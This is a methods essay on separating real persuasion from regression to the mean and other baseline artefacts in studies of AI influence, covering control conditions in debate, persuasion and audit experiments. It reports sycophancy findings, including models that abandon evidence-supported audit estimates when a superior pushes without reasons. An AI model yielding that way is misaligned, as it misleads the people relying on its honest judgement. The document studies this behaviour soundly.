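| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Initial disagreements | 475 | 200 | 675 |
| Sender's answer on the second draw | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| False adoption rate | 5% | 60% | 21% |

The receiver "adopts" the sender's answer in 21% of disagreements even though it never sees a message. In most of these cases, it was already more likely to give the sender's answer but happened to draw a different one first. With this baseline, the 30% adoption rate in the first section's example would have a corrected score of +0.11.

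This is regression to the mean again. Across all 1,000 questions, the receiver gives the sender's answer 32.5% of the time. Selecting only the disagreements makes that rate 0% on the first draw, and on the second draw it moves part of the way back to 32.5%. The second-draw rate equals (1 − ρ) times the average q, where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between questions. Here ρ is 0.34, and 0.66 × 32.5% gives the same 21%.

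Meanwhile, 144 of the 325 initial agreements turn into disagreements, so total agreement across all questions stays at 325. The false influence appears only because the evaluator has excluded these cases.

### How selection enters an evaluation

Persuasion studies often recruit strong believers in order to measure loss of confidence. The highest ratings in a pool are disproportionately likely to be inflated by error, so the recruits' average rating falls when they rate again, as in the 80-point example.

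Tests of influence between agents usually keep only the questions on which the agents first disagree. The adoption rate is defined on those questions, so it always risks counting changes that would have happened without a message. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses such disagreements to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to its user. It presents the same opposing answer both as a user's rebuttal and side by side with the model's own answer for the model to judge. Any false adoptions common to both presentations cancel when the two rates are compared, but they remain in each rate.

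When agents give ratings instead of discrete answers, selecting disagreements makes them appear to compromise. Suppose two agents' ratings have the same mean and a reliability of 0.8, and the evaluator picks cases where they are 40 points apart. The higher rating probably contains an upward error and the lower one a downward error. If both agents rate again without contact, the expected gap is 32 points.

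Selecting unstable questions also raises the false adoption rate. An evaluator may prefer questions that a model answers differently from run to run, since a message is more likely to change those answers. In the table above, keeping only the questions with a q of 0.60 would raise false adoption from 21% to 60%. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) treats the questions' position relative to a model's decision boundary as one of the settings that affect a flip rate, the share of answers that change under pushback, but usually go unstated. The inflation is worse if an evaluator picks questions because the model flipped on them in a pilot and then reports the pilot's flips as the result, since some of those questions would not flip in a new run.

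### Temperature zero and visible answers

Temperature controls how random a model's draws are. At zero, the software always takes the most probable next word, so the same prompt gives almost the same answer every time. Each q is then close to 0 or 1, so q(1 − q) is close to zero and false adoption nearly disappears.

The second prompt in an influence experiment is rarely identical to the first, because it usually contains the receiver's earlier answer and a new request. A model that is nearly undecided may switch its answer because of the wording alone. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of sampling but not this sensitivity, and some recent models don't allow it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) had to run GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude-Fable-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 at their default temperature on its accuracy benchmarks because those models accept no other setting.

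Showing the receiver its earlier answer reduces spontaneous revision in a different way, because the two answers are no longer independent draws. If the receiver repeats the visible answer with probability a and otherwise draws again, the false adoption rate is multiplied by 1 − a. When a is 0.8, the 21% in the example falls to about 4%.

A message can weaken this effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* planted earlier text in the conversation and found that this text anchored every tested model's answers when nobody applied pressure. Under pressure, the text gave little protection on average, and the amount varied by model. If a challenge lowered a from 0.8 to 0.3, false adoption would rise from 4% to 15%, even if the receiver were only drawing again and the sender's answer did not influence the draw. The message would have caused the additional changes without steering the receiver toward any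 particular answer.

If receivers only redrew their answers at random, as many would turn from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) instead found that empty challenges, which dispute an answer without offering another, turned correct answers wrong, but neither challenges nor plain re-asks corrected wrong ones. Spontaneous revision can therefore favor one direction, as it did in the small models whose beliefs Dhayalkar saw drift without a peer. The formulas above cover only random noise, so they can't predict this directional change.

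### The free-choice experiments

Psychologists have had a long dispute about selection that looks like attitude change. In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment, in which participants rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen object tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Researchers call the sum of these two movements the "spread", and for decades they took a positive spread as evidence that choosing changes what people like. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people reduce by liking it less.

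Chen and Risen objected that a choice also shows what a person liked beforehand. Suppose someone ranks one print seventh and another ninth, then chooses the ninth. She probably never preferred the seventh print as strongly as her first ranking suggested, so the chosen print will tend to rise in her second ranking even if her preferences never change. Calculating spread from the choice sorts people by their existing preferences, which alone can produce a positive spread.

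To test this, Chen and Risen had some participants choose between the two rankings and others choose after both, when the choice could not have affected the rankings. In the first experiment, with 80 people, the spread was 2.20 places when the choice came between the rankings and 1.75 when it came last, which was not a significant difference. In the second, with 100 people who knew they would receive the print they chose, the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.06). About four-fifths of the apparent effect in the first experiment, and about half in the second, therefore appeared even when the choice could not have caused it.

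Many earlier free-choice studies had control groups whose members ranked the objects twice without choosing, but these groups did not solve the problem. Researchers dropped the people in the choice group who had picked the object they first ranked lower, typically about a quarter. They could not drop the matching people from the control group, because they did not know what those people would have chosen. When Chen and Risen applied this procedure to their own first experiment, they got a significant difference (p = 0.046) between two groups that did not differ when handled the same way. An agent evaluation would repeat the error if it discarded questions from the message run after seeing the answers but kept every question in the control run.

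The critique also corrected a chance baseline. In a 2007 study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. They picked the rejected sticker 37% of the time, and the researchers compared this with a chance rate of 50%. But there are six possible orders of preference for stickers A, B and C. A child who chooses A over B has probably ruled out three of them, and would prefer B to C in only one of the remaining three. If preferences didn't change, the expected rate is therefore closer to 33%, so 37% is no evidence that rejecting a sticker made it less attractive.

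Chen and Risen also tried to prove mathematically that the design always produces positive spread when preferences are stable and ratings are noisy. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong because it assumes the gap between two items' first ratings will persist in their second ratings, which ignores regression to the mean. In their model, each rating can miss the true preference by at most one point. In one case, an observed gap of 5 can arise only from a true gap of 3, so the expected gap in the second ratings is 3.

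This shrinkage works against the bias that Chen and Risen identified. When the first ratings are equal, there is no gap to shrink, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the false spread is positive under mild assumptions. When the first ratings are further apart, the spread can be negative. They still regard the design as flawed, since an experiment on people with fixed preferences should give an expected result of zero. Because the sign can change, an evaluator has to work out both the size and the sign of a selection effect for the particular selection rule.

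The older experiments had detected a real effect of choice on preference but had measured it from the wrong baseline. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that used designs free of the artefact, with 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49).

### Dialogues with people who believe conspiracy theories

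Selecting believers could produce the same kind of error in studies of AI persuasion. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026) tested whether talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they found credible, a model restated it in one sentence, and they rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who rated it 50 or more. They rated the same statement again after the AI interaction.

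The second experiment randomly assigned 903 such believers to three groups. One had a three-round dialogue in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, another read a single tailored message from the same model, and the control group talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

| Group | First rating | Second rating | Fall | Fall beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
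| Full dialogue | 80.49 | 65.89 | 14.59 | 13.19 |
| Single message | 80.82 | 69.06 | 11.76 | 10.36 |
| Unrelated dialogue (control) | 80.62 | 79.22 | 1.40 | |

The controls met the same entry requirement, so their fall of 1.40 points estimates regression to the mean plus any other drift between the two ratings. That is about a tenth of the fall after the full dialogue. As another check, the paper compares people with different starting beliefs. In the groups that received counterarguments, belief fell across nearly the whole range of starting beliefs, while the change in the control group stayed close to zero across that range.

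The fall of 1.40 is smaller than the 6 points in the earlier example, where the receivers also averaged 80, because this group's average was closer to that of the pool it was selected from. Most of the selection happened when participants named a theory they found credible, before they gave the first rating. Only the cut at 50 used the rating itself, and it removed 126 of 1,167 people. Depending on how low those people's ratings were, the whole pool averaged roughly 72 to 77, which is 3 to 9 points below the selected group. With an assumed reliability of 0.8, the expected fall is between 0.7 and 1.7 points.

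The paper's other experiment, with 1,290 people, had no untreated group. Belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard dialogue and by 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning. If the second experiment's drift of 1.4 points applies here too, it accounts for about an eighth of the larger fall but more than a third of the smaller one. That assumption is fairly credible because the two experiments had nearly the same entry rule and procedure.

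A missing control group does less harm when participants are randomly assigned to be persuaded in opposite directions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people for a theory they were uncertain about, and the starting ratings averaged about 55. They then randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for the theory or against it. They left out a no-conversation group because control groups in earlier work had barely changed. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points in one group and fell by 12.1 in the other. Any spontaneous drift was common to both groups, so it cancels in the total difference of 25.7 points.

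Drift affects the comparison between how well the AI promoted theories and how well it debunked them. If everyone's belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, arguing for the theory raised belief by 15.0 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 10.7. The gap would then grow from 1.5 points, which was not significant, to 4.3. Nobody knows whether uncertain people drift this way, because the 1.4-point figure comes from firm believers.

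### A move towards balance without a control group

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (July 2026) asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated it again. On average they moved slightly towards more balanced positions, which Pohl and colleagues attribute to the comments. The study had no group that rated the topics twice without reading the comments.

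The design can't show how much of the pattern in who moved where came from the comments and how much from regression to the mean. People who start at 2 can only stay or move down, and some of them gave a 2 by chance and would move towards the middle on a second rating even without reading anything. In the study's statistical model, a person's initial stance predicted the shift, which both regression to the mean and the limits of the scale would produce. Pohl and colleagues also point out that the scale makes some such relationship inevitable.

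Average support for basic income fell by 0.43 points among people who read a statement in favour of it and by 0.36 among those who read a statement against it. Regression to the mean doesn't explain these falls, because the study kept people whatever their initial stance, and under the stable-score-plus-noise model an unselected group has the same average both times. But people might have become less supportive just by thinking about the question for a few minutes, and only a group that answered twice without reading a statement could rule this out.

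Each participant received one of three sets of comments at random: mostly in favour, mostly against, or more neutral. Since regression affects all three groups equally, comparing their final stances would show the effect of reading one set instead of another, but not the effect of reading comments compared with reading none.

The missing group also affects the study's main question, whether language models can predict how people update. The most accurate of the six main models, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, missed people's second ratings by 0.64 points on average. Some of that error must come from random changes in people's answers, which even a perfect simulation could not predict. A group that answered twice with no comments would have shown roughly how much of the error comes from these changes.

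### Remedies and their limits

An evaluator can reduce the noise by measuring the receiver several times before the message. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging four ratings raises reliability from 0.8 to 0.94. If receivers are selected because their average rating is 80, from a pool with a mean of 50, their ratings should then fall by 1.8 points, compared with 6 if they were selected on a single rating. Repeated ratings are easy to collect from models, but people remember their earlier answers. If they repeat a rating from memory, they repeat its error too, and the average is less reliable than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

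For discrete answers, the evaluator can sample the receiver's answer several times and keep only the questions on which it disagrees with the sender every time. In the example with q values of 0.05 and 0.60, the false adoption rate falls from 21% with one draw to 13% with two and 6% with five. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a similar filter. It keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped, which also removes answers that depend on option order.

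Such a filter changes what the score measures. In the example, questions with a q of 0.60 make up 30% of the disagreements after one draw but only about 1% after five. The score then measures the sender's influence on answers the receiver holds firmly, and gives little information about the uncertain questions where a message might matter most. Filtering on the first answers also can't remove noise from the later ones. The study counts a question as sycophantic if at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer, so each added opinion makes a chance change more likely to be counted. If a sampled model had a 5% chance of drifting to the stated answer each time, three attempts would produce a false positive on 14% of questions.

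Another remedy is to select cases with one measurement and score them from another. The evaluator picks receivers by their first rating, asks again, and uses the second rating as the starting point. In the 80-point example, the expected rating has already fallen to 74 before the message arrives, so the selection doesn't cause any later fall. The evaluator must keep every selected case. With discrete answers, 21% of the receivers will already have moved to the sender's answer on the second draw, and dropping them would bring the selection effect back. Because these receivers stay in the group, the evaluator has to report the change in agreement across the whole group instead of an adoption rate among disagreements. The two measurements also need independent errors, so a model should not see its first answer when it gives the second.

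The evaluator can also adjust for the first score by fitting an equation that predicts the final score from the first score and the experimental condition. In a randomised experiment, this removes chance differences between the groups' starting scores. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did this and got an effect of 13.20 points for the full dialogue, almost the same as the raw difference of 13.19, because their groups had started at nearly the same level.

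The adjustment requires a group that doesn't receive the message. If every receiver gets it, an evaluator can't use the equation to tell whether high scorers fell because of noise or because the message worked better on them. The adjustment can also give misleading results when the groups differ for reasons other than chance, as two different models do. Suppose one model's ratings average 70 and the other's 50, both with a reliability of 0.8, and an evaluator compares cases in which each gave a first rating of 60. When asked again, the first model will average 62 and the second 58. The evaluator would mistake this 4-point difference for a difference in how the models responded to a message, even though neither received one.

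These remedies deal with random noise and selection, but they don't remove systematic drift, such as a model changing correct answers to wrong ones when it has to reconsider. To measure that drift, the evaluator has to ask some receivers the same question again without the message.

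## Control conditions and the claim each one supports

A control condition repeats an experiment without some part of the treatment. If nothing else differs, the difference between the two runs measures the effect of that part. The table lists the usual controls roughly in order of how much of the original treatment they keep, starting with the least. The more a control keeps, the smaller the part of the treatment whose effect is being measured.

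| Control | What stays equal | What the remaining difference measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second question | The question | Everything that happened between the first answer and the last | It counts spontaneous revision as influence |
| Re-ask | A second chance to answer | The message and any extra thought it prompts | Its wording may favour keeping or changing the answer |
| Reflection | The number of rounds | Contact with other agents | Reflection can itself improve or damage answers |
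| Placebo message | The presence, length and format of a message | The content that the placebo omits | The placebo may persuade, distract or signal disagreement |
| Neutral conversation | Time spent talking with the model | The stance the model argues for | A model with no assigned stance may still lean to one side |
| Same text, different source | The words of the message | The effect of who appears to have written it | The label may carry information the receiver is right to use |

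A control further down the table doesn't always give a higher baseline. In the first section's invented example, the receiver reached the sender's answer more often after reflection than after a placebo message.

### Asking once and asking again

An evaluator who compares a receiver's first and last answers without a control run assumes that the answer would otherwise have stayed the same. The previous section showed that this assumption can be badly wrong.

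With random assignment, researchers don't have to ask anyone the same question twice. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans about policy proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they randomly assigned participants either to discuss the proposal with a model for three minutes before answering or to answer without a conversation. Everyone recorded support or opposition only once. The answers from people who had no conversation show where the others would probably have stood without one, so the researchers didn't need to ask beforehand. However, such data can't be used to calculate an adoption rate, because nobody knows who disagreed with the model to begin with.

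When the receiver answers once before the message and once after it, the re-ask control also asks twice but leaves out the message. Subtracting the control result leaves the effect of the message as a whole, including the sender's identity, the disagreement, any reasons given and any extra thought they prompt.

### An audit experiment with fifteen follow-up messages

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) used a re-ask control to test how nine models respond to workplace pressure. Each model assisted a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer and estimated one account balance, such as the allowance for customers who may not pay. Management's figure was always $1.1 million below what the audit team expected. Management gave two reasons for the gap, each accounting for $550,000, but had documents for only one. The evidence therefore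 supported an estimate halfway between management's figure and the audit team's.

Wang ran six such cases eight times on each model, for 48 first-turn trials per model, then continued each trial separately with each of 15 follow-up messages. In six of these messages, the engagement partner (who directs the audit), a peer or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) called the estimate too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, without giving reasons. Eight others added a sentence to the partner's or the CFO's challenge. The last message, the control, asked the model to confirm its estimate or revise it if necessary.

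Each of the 15 messages branches separately from the same first answer, so no message affects the response to another, and the model has exactly one chance to change its answer after each. The analysis includes only the 371 of 432 trials in which the model's first estimate was the one the evidence supported. The control replies come from these same trials, so any regression to the mean affects them too.

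A model counted as yielding if its estimate moved more than $110,000 in the direction the challenger requested. Wang analysed the three GPT-6 and three Claude models together (269 trials in total) because they responded similarly.

| Challenger and request | Estimates that moved as requested | Control estimates that moved the same way | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, higher | 25% | 3.7% | +20.8 |
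| Peer, higher | 19% | 3.7% | +15.2 |
| CFO, higher | 4% | 3.7% | +0.7 |
| Partner, lower | 2% | 0% | +2.2 |
| Peer, lower | 1% | 0% | +1.5 |
| CFO, lower | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

The baseline subtracted from each row counts only revisions in the requested direction. Without a challenge, the models raised 3.7% of their estimates and never lowered one, so the baseline is 3.7% for a request to go higher and zero for a request to go lower. If an evaluator instead subtracted the overall revision rate of 3.7% from every row, the CFO's request for a lower estimate would score −3.7 points. That would look like backfire, but the negative score would come entirely from upward revisions made without a challenge.

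Subtracting the control rate also removes most of the apparent effect of the CFO's request for a higher estimate. The models raised about 4% of their estimates after the request and nearly as many without it.

Besides lacking disagreement, the control includes an invitation to confirm the estimate, whereas a challenge includes a request to reconsider it. That request alone might prompt a revision, but it is unlikely to explain the partner's effect, because the CFO's message includes the same request and had almost no effect on the GPT-6 and Claude models.

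The 20.8 points are an average over very different models and cases. When the partner asked for a higher estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 complied in 2% of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50%. Two of the three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, followed the partner in both directions. When the partner asked for a lower estimate, Gemma complied in all 38 of its trials and Qwen in 43 of 48. Neither model changed its estimate in the control, so their raw and corrected rates are the same.

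### A sentence about a meeting room

Wang also wanted to know whether a career incentive changes how models respond. In some messages, the partner added that the promotion round was next month and that the associate would have a good chance after doing well on this audit. Comparing these messages with the plain challenge would mix the effect of the incentive with the effect of adding any sentence. Wang therefore wrote a neutral sentence of about the same length, saying when and where the next team meeting would be.

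Averaged over both directions, Qwen yielded to the partner's plain challenge in 91% of trials, to the challenge with the neutral meeting notice in 42%, and to the challenge with the promotion hint in 1%. Yielding was 90 points lower with the hint than with the plain challenge, but only 41 of those points can be due to what the hint says, because adding a sentence about a conference room also lowered yielding by 49 points. Wang doesn't explain why an irrelevant sentence had so large an effect on this model.

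A control condition gives a baseline for one outcome at a time, and yielding isn't the only possible outcome. The CFO's incentive was a hint of a job with the client. Claude Opus 5.5 never yielded to the CFO, whether the CFO used the job hint or a neutral sentence, so the hint had no influence on this measure. But the models could also refer the matter to a more senior member of the firm. In the CFO trials, Opus did this every time with the job hint and never with the neutral sentence. An evaluator who recorded only the estimates would have missed this change.

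### Reflection in MAD Bench

Batra and colleagues ran their debates on MAD Bench, a set of 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and safety. They ran the reflection control on the same questions, with the same number of rounds. In reflection, each of the three copies of the model gets the same round message as in the debate, but without the other agents' responses.

For this comparison, the researchers took the responses in which an agent changed its previous answer, cut each one off before the agent had written any reasoning, and forced it to answer immediately. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer matched the one in the agent's full response in 65.4% of the changes made in debate, compared with 22.3% of those made in reflection. These match rates are easy to mistake for adoption rates.

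These figures measure when a new answer becomes predictable. They support the narrow claim that an agent which changes its mind in debate has often settled on the new answer before writing out any reasons for it. They don't measure how often agents changed their answers, because the calculation leaves out every response that kept the previous one. The figure could still have been 65.4% if debate had caused a tenth as many changes. They also don't measure how often agents moved to a peer's answer, since the forced answer only has to match whatever the agent wrote later.

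Looking only at changes creates a selection problem, because debate and reflection may produce changes on different questions. To check this, Batra and colleagues also compared the two conditions on questions where both produced at least one change, and the average gap was still 40.9 percentage points. The gap was smaller in the other two models (52.4% against 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% against 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B).

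The researchers also tested whether the gap depends on the amount of text before the forced answer. On Qwen, they replaced the receiver's own reasoning with a neutral sentence, repeated to the same length. The gap remained, at 62.9% for debate against 15.6% for reflection. When they instead inserted reasoning the model had written for a different question, the gap almost vanished, at 52.6% against 48.0%. It narrowed mostly because the reflection figure more than doubled. The debate figure alone, which fell from about 65% to 53%, would have suggested that the unrelated reasoning had only a modest effect.

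The reflection control matches the number of rounds but not the amount of computation. In longer, twelve-round runs, Qwen's responses grew by an average of 224 characters between turns 1 and 11 of a debate and shrank by 69 when the same agents worked alone. The debating agents also had more to read. Extra processing could therefore explain part of the difference between the conditions.

Reflection can also make answers worse, which makes debate look better by comparison. Llama's accuracy fell when its copies reconsidered alone, so debate clearly beat reflection. But debate gained only 0.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote on the first answers, with a confidence interval that included zero. Debate therefore protected Llama from the harm of repeated reconsideration, but there is little evidence that it improved on stopping after the first vote.

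### Equal chances to change

A receiver that has more turns also has more chances to agree by accident. If it has probability p of spontaneously assenting on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one assent in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a receiver has a 5% chance of switching its answer on each turn without persuasion, its chance of switching at least once is 18.5% over four turns and 40% over ten. Suppose a sender gets four turns to persuade a receiver, and 25% of receivers give in. With a control in which the receiver answers only once more, the corrected score is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.95, or +0.21. With a four-turn control, it is (0.25 − 0.185) / 0.815, or +0.08. Most of the apparent influence in the first comparison comes from the extra turns.

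This formula applies if the evaluator ends the conversation at the first assent or counts an assent on any turn. If only the final answer counts, the baseline is lower because some receivers will have changed back. If receivers who assent have a 50% chance of changing back on each later turn, the baseline after four turns is about 9%. The control run should therefore have the same number of turns and the same scoring rule as the persuasion run.

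Models keep changing their answers when left alone. In the twelve-round runs of MAD Bench, at least one of the three Llama agents changed its answer after the first turn in 86% of the groups that only reflected and 30% of the groups that debated. If all changes were independent, a chance of about 6% per agent per turn would produce the 86%. A control with only one extra question would have missed nearly all of this instability.

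*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people in which one persuasion group had a different number of turns from the control group. Participants in the control group rated one claim but discussed an unrelated topic with the model, such as whether dogs are better than cats, always for four turns. Two of the three persuasion groups also had four turns, but people who discussed a decision from their own lives had between two and ten. All the persuasion groups moved significantly more than the control group. For the personal decisions, however, that difference combines the effect of the arguments with the effects of a different kind of claim and a different number of turns.

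The control group was also very small. The three persuasion groups account for 162 of the 171 conversations in the comparison, which leaves nine. The model always argued for the claim if the participant rated it at 50 or below out of 100, and against it otherwise, so regression to the mean would count as persuasion. Nine conversations give only a rough estimate of the size of that effect.

The control must also give agents as many chances to give a valid answer as the debate does. Agents in MAD Bench failed to give a readable answer more often in the first round than in later rounds, and the researchers scored these failures as wrong. Across all questions, debate looks about three percentage points more accurate than the first vote. On questions where every agent gave a readable answer at the start and the end, the gain is 0.5 to 1.2 points.

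Participants can also skip the treatment they are assigned. In 391 of the conversations assigned in the political persuasion experiment, the participant waited out the timer without sending the model a message. Aldahoul and colleagues kept these cases in their main analysis because the control group has no equivalent cases to drop. Removing them raised the main estimate slightly, from an odds ratio of 1.48 to 1.58.

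### Placebo messages

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a placebo in an experiment on explanations of electricity forecasts. A conventional statistical model predicted a household's weekly consumption, and language models wrote short explanations of the predictions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then acted as judges, estimating the size of each forecast's error and rating their confidence from 1 to 5.

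The placebo was a real explanation of a different week's forecast. It had the same style, format and subject matter as the correct explanation.

| Condition | Correct judgements | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Placebo explanation | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |

Accuracy barely differed. Confidence rose with the real explanation (p = 0.002), and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text caused the rise. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the placebo and no explanation just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), so it doesn't establish that irrelevant text raises confidence. The difference between the real and placebo explanations wasn't significant either (p = 0.12), but that doesn't show that they raise confidence equally. If the averages are taken at face value, about two-thirds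 of the rise came from the presence of text and the rest from its content.

Another of their experiments shows why the control must contain the same information as the treatment. The explanations restated the forecast data and the model's usual error rates in words. Mean confidence was 3.33 among judges who saw neither these figures nor an explanation, 3.81 among those who saw only the figures, and 3.92 among those who saw both. Most of the increase therefore came with the figures, and the difference between the last two groups wasn't significant.

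The study's largest effect came from an experiment without a placebo. The researchers altered the input data to make forecasts unreliable and asked the judges to flag those forecasts. The judges caught 30% of them without an explanation and 15% with one. Since no judge saw an explanation of a different forecast, the result can't show whether the content of the explanations reassured the judges or any fluent text would have had the same effect.

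### Can a placebo be inert?

An ideal placebo would not change the receiver at all. Wang's meeting notice shows that this is hard to achieve even with a sentence unrelated to the task. It is harder still with messages about the task, because even an empty reply can look like an objection, especially if agents in the system normally comment only when they object.

A message can persuade without containing an argument. Moore and colleagues tested three simulated receivers, which were language models playing human participants. In one condition, GPT-5 argued with them. In another, the sender only repeated in each turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. Two of the receivers moved further in response to the bare statement than to GPT-5's arguments. One of them started with a belief of 0.03 that governments should have the right to censor the internet. Its belief was still 0.03 after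 GPT-5's arguments, but rose to 0.92 after the repeated statement. With that statement as the placebo, GPT-5's arguments would get a negative score. The third receiver, which updated an explicit network of beliefs, moved less in response to the bare statement than to GPT-5, so a placebo's strength can depend on the receiver.

MAD Bench contains a sign of the same difficulty. Batra and colleagues measured how strongly a receiver preferred the peer's answer, Y, to its own earlier answer, X:

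m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

They then blocked the parts of the network that let the receiver read the peer's message. They expressed the result as a share of the peer's influence, using a message of neutral filler of the same length as the zero point. Blocking removed 132% of the influence on Llama and 117% on Gemma. The researchers interpreted these figures as "all of the effect". A share above 100% means blocking the message moved the receiver further from the peer's answer than replacing it with filler did. Either the filler still had some effect, or blocking disturbed the model in other ways.

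Whether a placebo message should be inert depends on the claim. A claim about a message's total influence should rest on a comparison with a run that has no message, because an active placebo would hide part of the effect. To isolate the influence of the content, researchers should use an active placebo that matches the real message in every effect except that of its content. If both messages signal disagreement equally strongly, for example, subtracting the placebo's effect from the real message's effect removes the influence of that signal and leaves the effect of the content.

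An evaluator can check how much a placebo itself changes answers by also running a re-ask control. In the invented example, the placebo baseline was 22% and the re-ask baseline was 16%, so receiving an empty message accounted for 6 percentage points. To find out how much of that comes from signaling disagreement, the evaluator could compare two placebos, one from a peer who has read the answer but gives no opinion, and one from a peer who disagrees but gives no alternative or reasons.

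Subtracting a placebo also assumes that the effects of a message's parts add up. Batra and colleagues tested this by splitting peer messages into the stated answer and the reasoning. On Qwen, compared with reflection, the answer alone raised m by 0.59, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the full message by 1.95. The two separate effects nearly sum to the full effect, so the estimated effect of the reasoning is about the same whether the evaluator tests it alone (1.31) or subtracts the answer's effect from the full message's (1.36).

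On Llama, the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning added up to 0.69 less than their combined effect, so the reasoning had 0.69 more effect alongside a stated answer than alone. On Gemma, the separate effects added up to 0.43 more than the combined effect, so the reasoning had less effect alongside an answer. The influence of reasoning on these models therefore has no single value, and an evaluator who reports a figure needs to state which comparison produced it.

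### Neutral conversations

For a study of dialogue, the closest thing to a placebo is a conversation in which the model doesn't argue for a side. In addition to the group that had no conversation, Aldahoul and colleagues included a condition in which they instructed Claude 4.5 Sonnet to present both sides of the proposal. In the other four conditions, they used models that their earlier tests had placed on the conservative or liberal side of the topic. They instructed some of these models to argue for that side and told the rest only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

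The results are odds ratios. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and an odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The analysis first used the neutral and no-conversation groups together as the baseline, then each group alone. The ratio for persuasion overall was 1.48 with both groups, 1.49 with only the no-conversation group and 1.48 with only the neutral group. For models without instructions to argue, it was 0.98 with all three baselines. The extra effect of those instructions was 3.36, 3.44 and 3.38, in the same order.

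This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. The main estimates compare the conservative arm with the liberal arm, so the baseline largely cancels. If C and L are the odds of a conservative answer in the two arms and B is the odds in the baseline, then

(C / B) / (L / B) = C / L

Instructions to argue the conservative side raised the odds of a conservative answer to 2.16 times the baseline, and instructions to argue the liberal side lowered them to 0.65 times the baseline. The odds were therefore 3.3 times as high under the conservative instructions as under the liberal ones, and this ratio does not depend on the baseline.

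The baseline still matters for comparing the two directions. On these figures, the conservative arguments look more effective, but if the baseline odds were about 19% higher, both sides would have changed the odds by the same factor, 1.82. The odds in the neutral group were 1.03 times those in the no-conversation group, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.27. The neutral conversation therefore had no detectable effect, but the interval does not rule out an effect large enough to erase the difference between the two sides. The interval also extends slightly past 1.25, the smallest effect of interest the researchers had set in advance for a single arm.

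*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with a model assigned no stance can be a poor baseline for zero influence. In the study, 616 people in the UK rated on an 11-point scale whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Three groups then spoke for up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to maintain one position, the opposite position, or no particular position, depending on the group. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

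Compared with the control group, people who spoke to the model with no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This shift changes the comparison between the other two groups.

| Baseline | Model held "not far enough" | Model held "too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Short recording, no model | 0.96 points towards its position | 0.38 points towards its position |
| Conversation with no assigned position | 0.59 points towards its position | 0.75 points towards its position |

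"Not far enough" was much more persuasive than "too far" when measured against the recording, but slightly less persuasive when measured against the undirected conversation. The two groups are 1.34 points apart in both rows because changing the control moves only the zero point.

The first row shows how far a conversation with each version of the model moved people compared with stating their own views in a recording. The second shows how much the instruction to hold a position added to the effect the model had without that instruction, but it doesn't measure persuasion from neutrality, because the undirected model already favoured one side. The recording is an imperfect control. It let people think about the topic and express a view, but the conversations lasted more than ten minutes on average, so the groups also differed in how long they spent on the subject.

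The studies differ in model, topic, length and medium, and any of these could explain why only one found that the more neutral conversation had an effect. Their instructions also differed. Asking a model to present both sides restrains it, while giving it no position leaves its usual tendencies in place. An evaluator who wants a neutral conversation has to test whether it is neutral, which requires a control group that doesn't discuss the topic with the model.

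A conversation about something else, such as Moore and colleagues' control conversation about dogs and cats, avoids this problem because the model never discusses the claim. But this control doesn't match the time people spend thinking about the claim, so a difference from it can include changes that people would have made after thinking on their own for a few minutes.

### The same words from a different source

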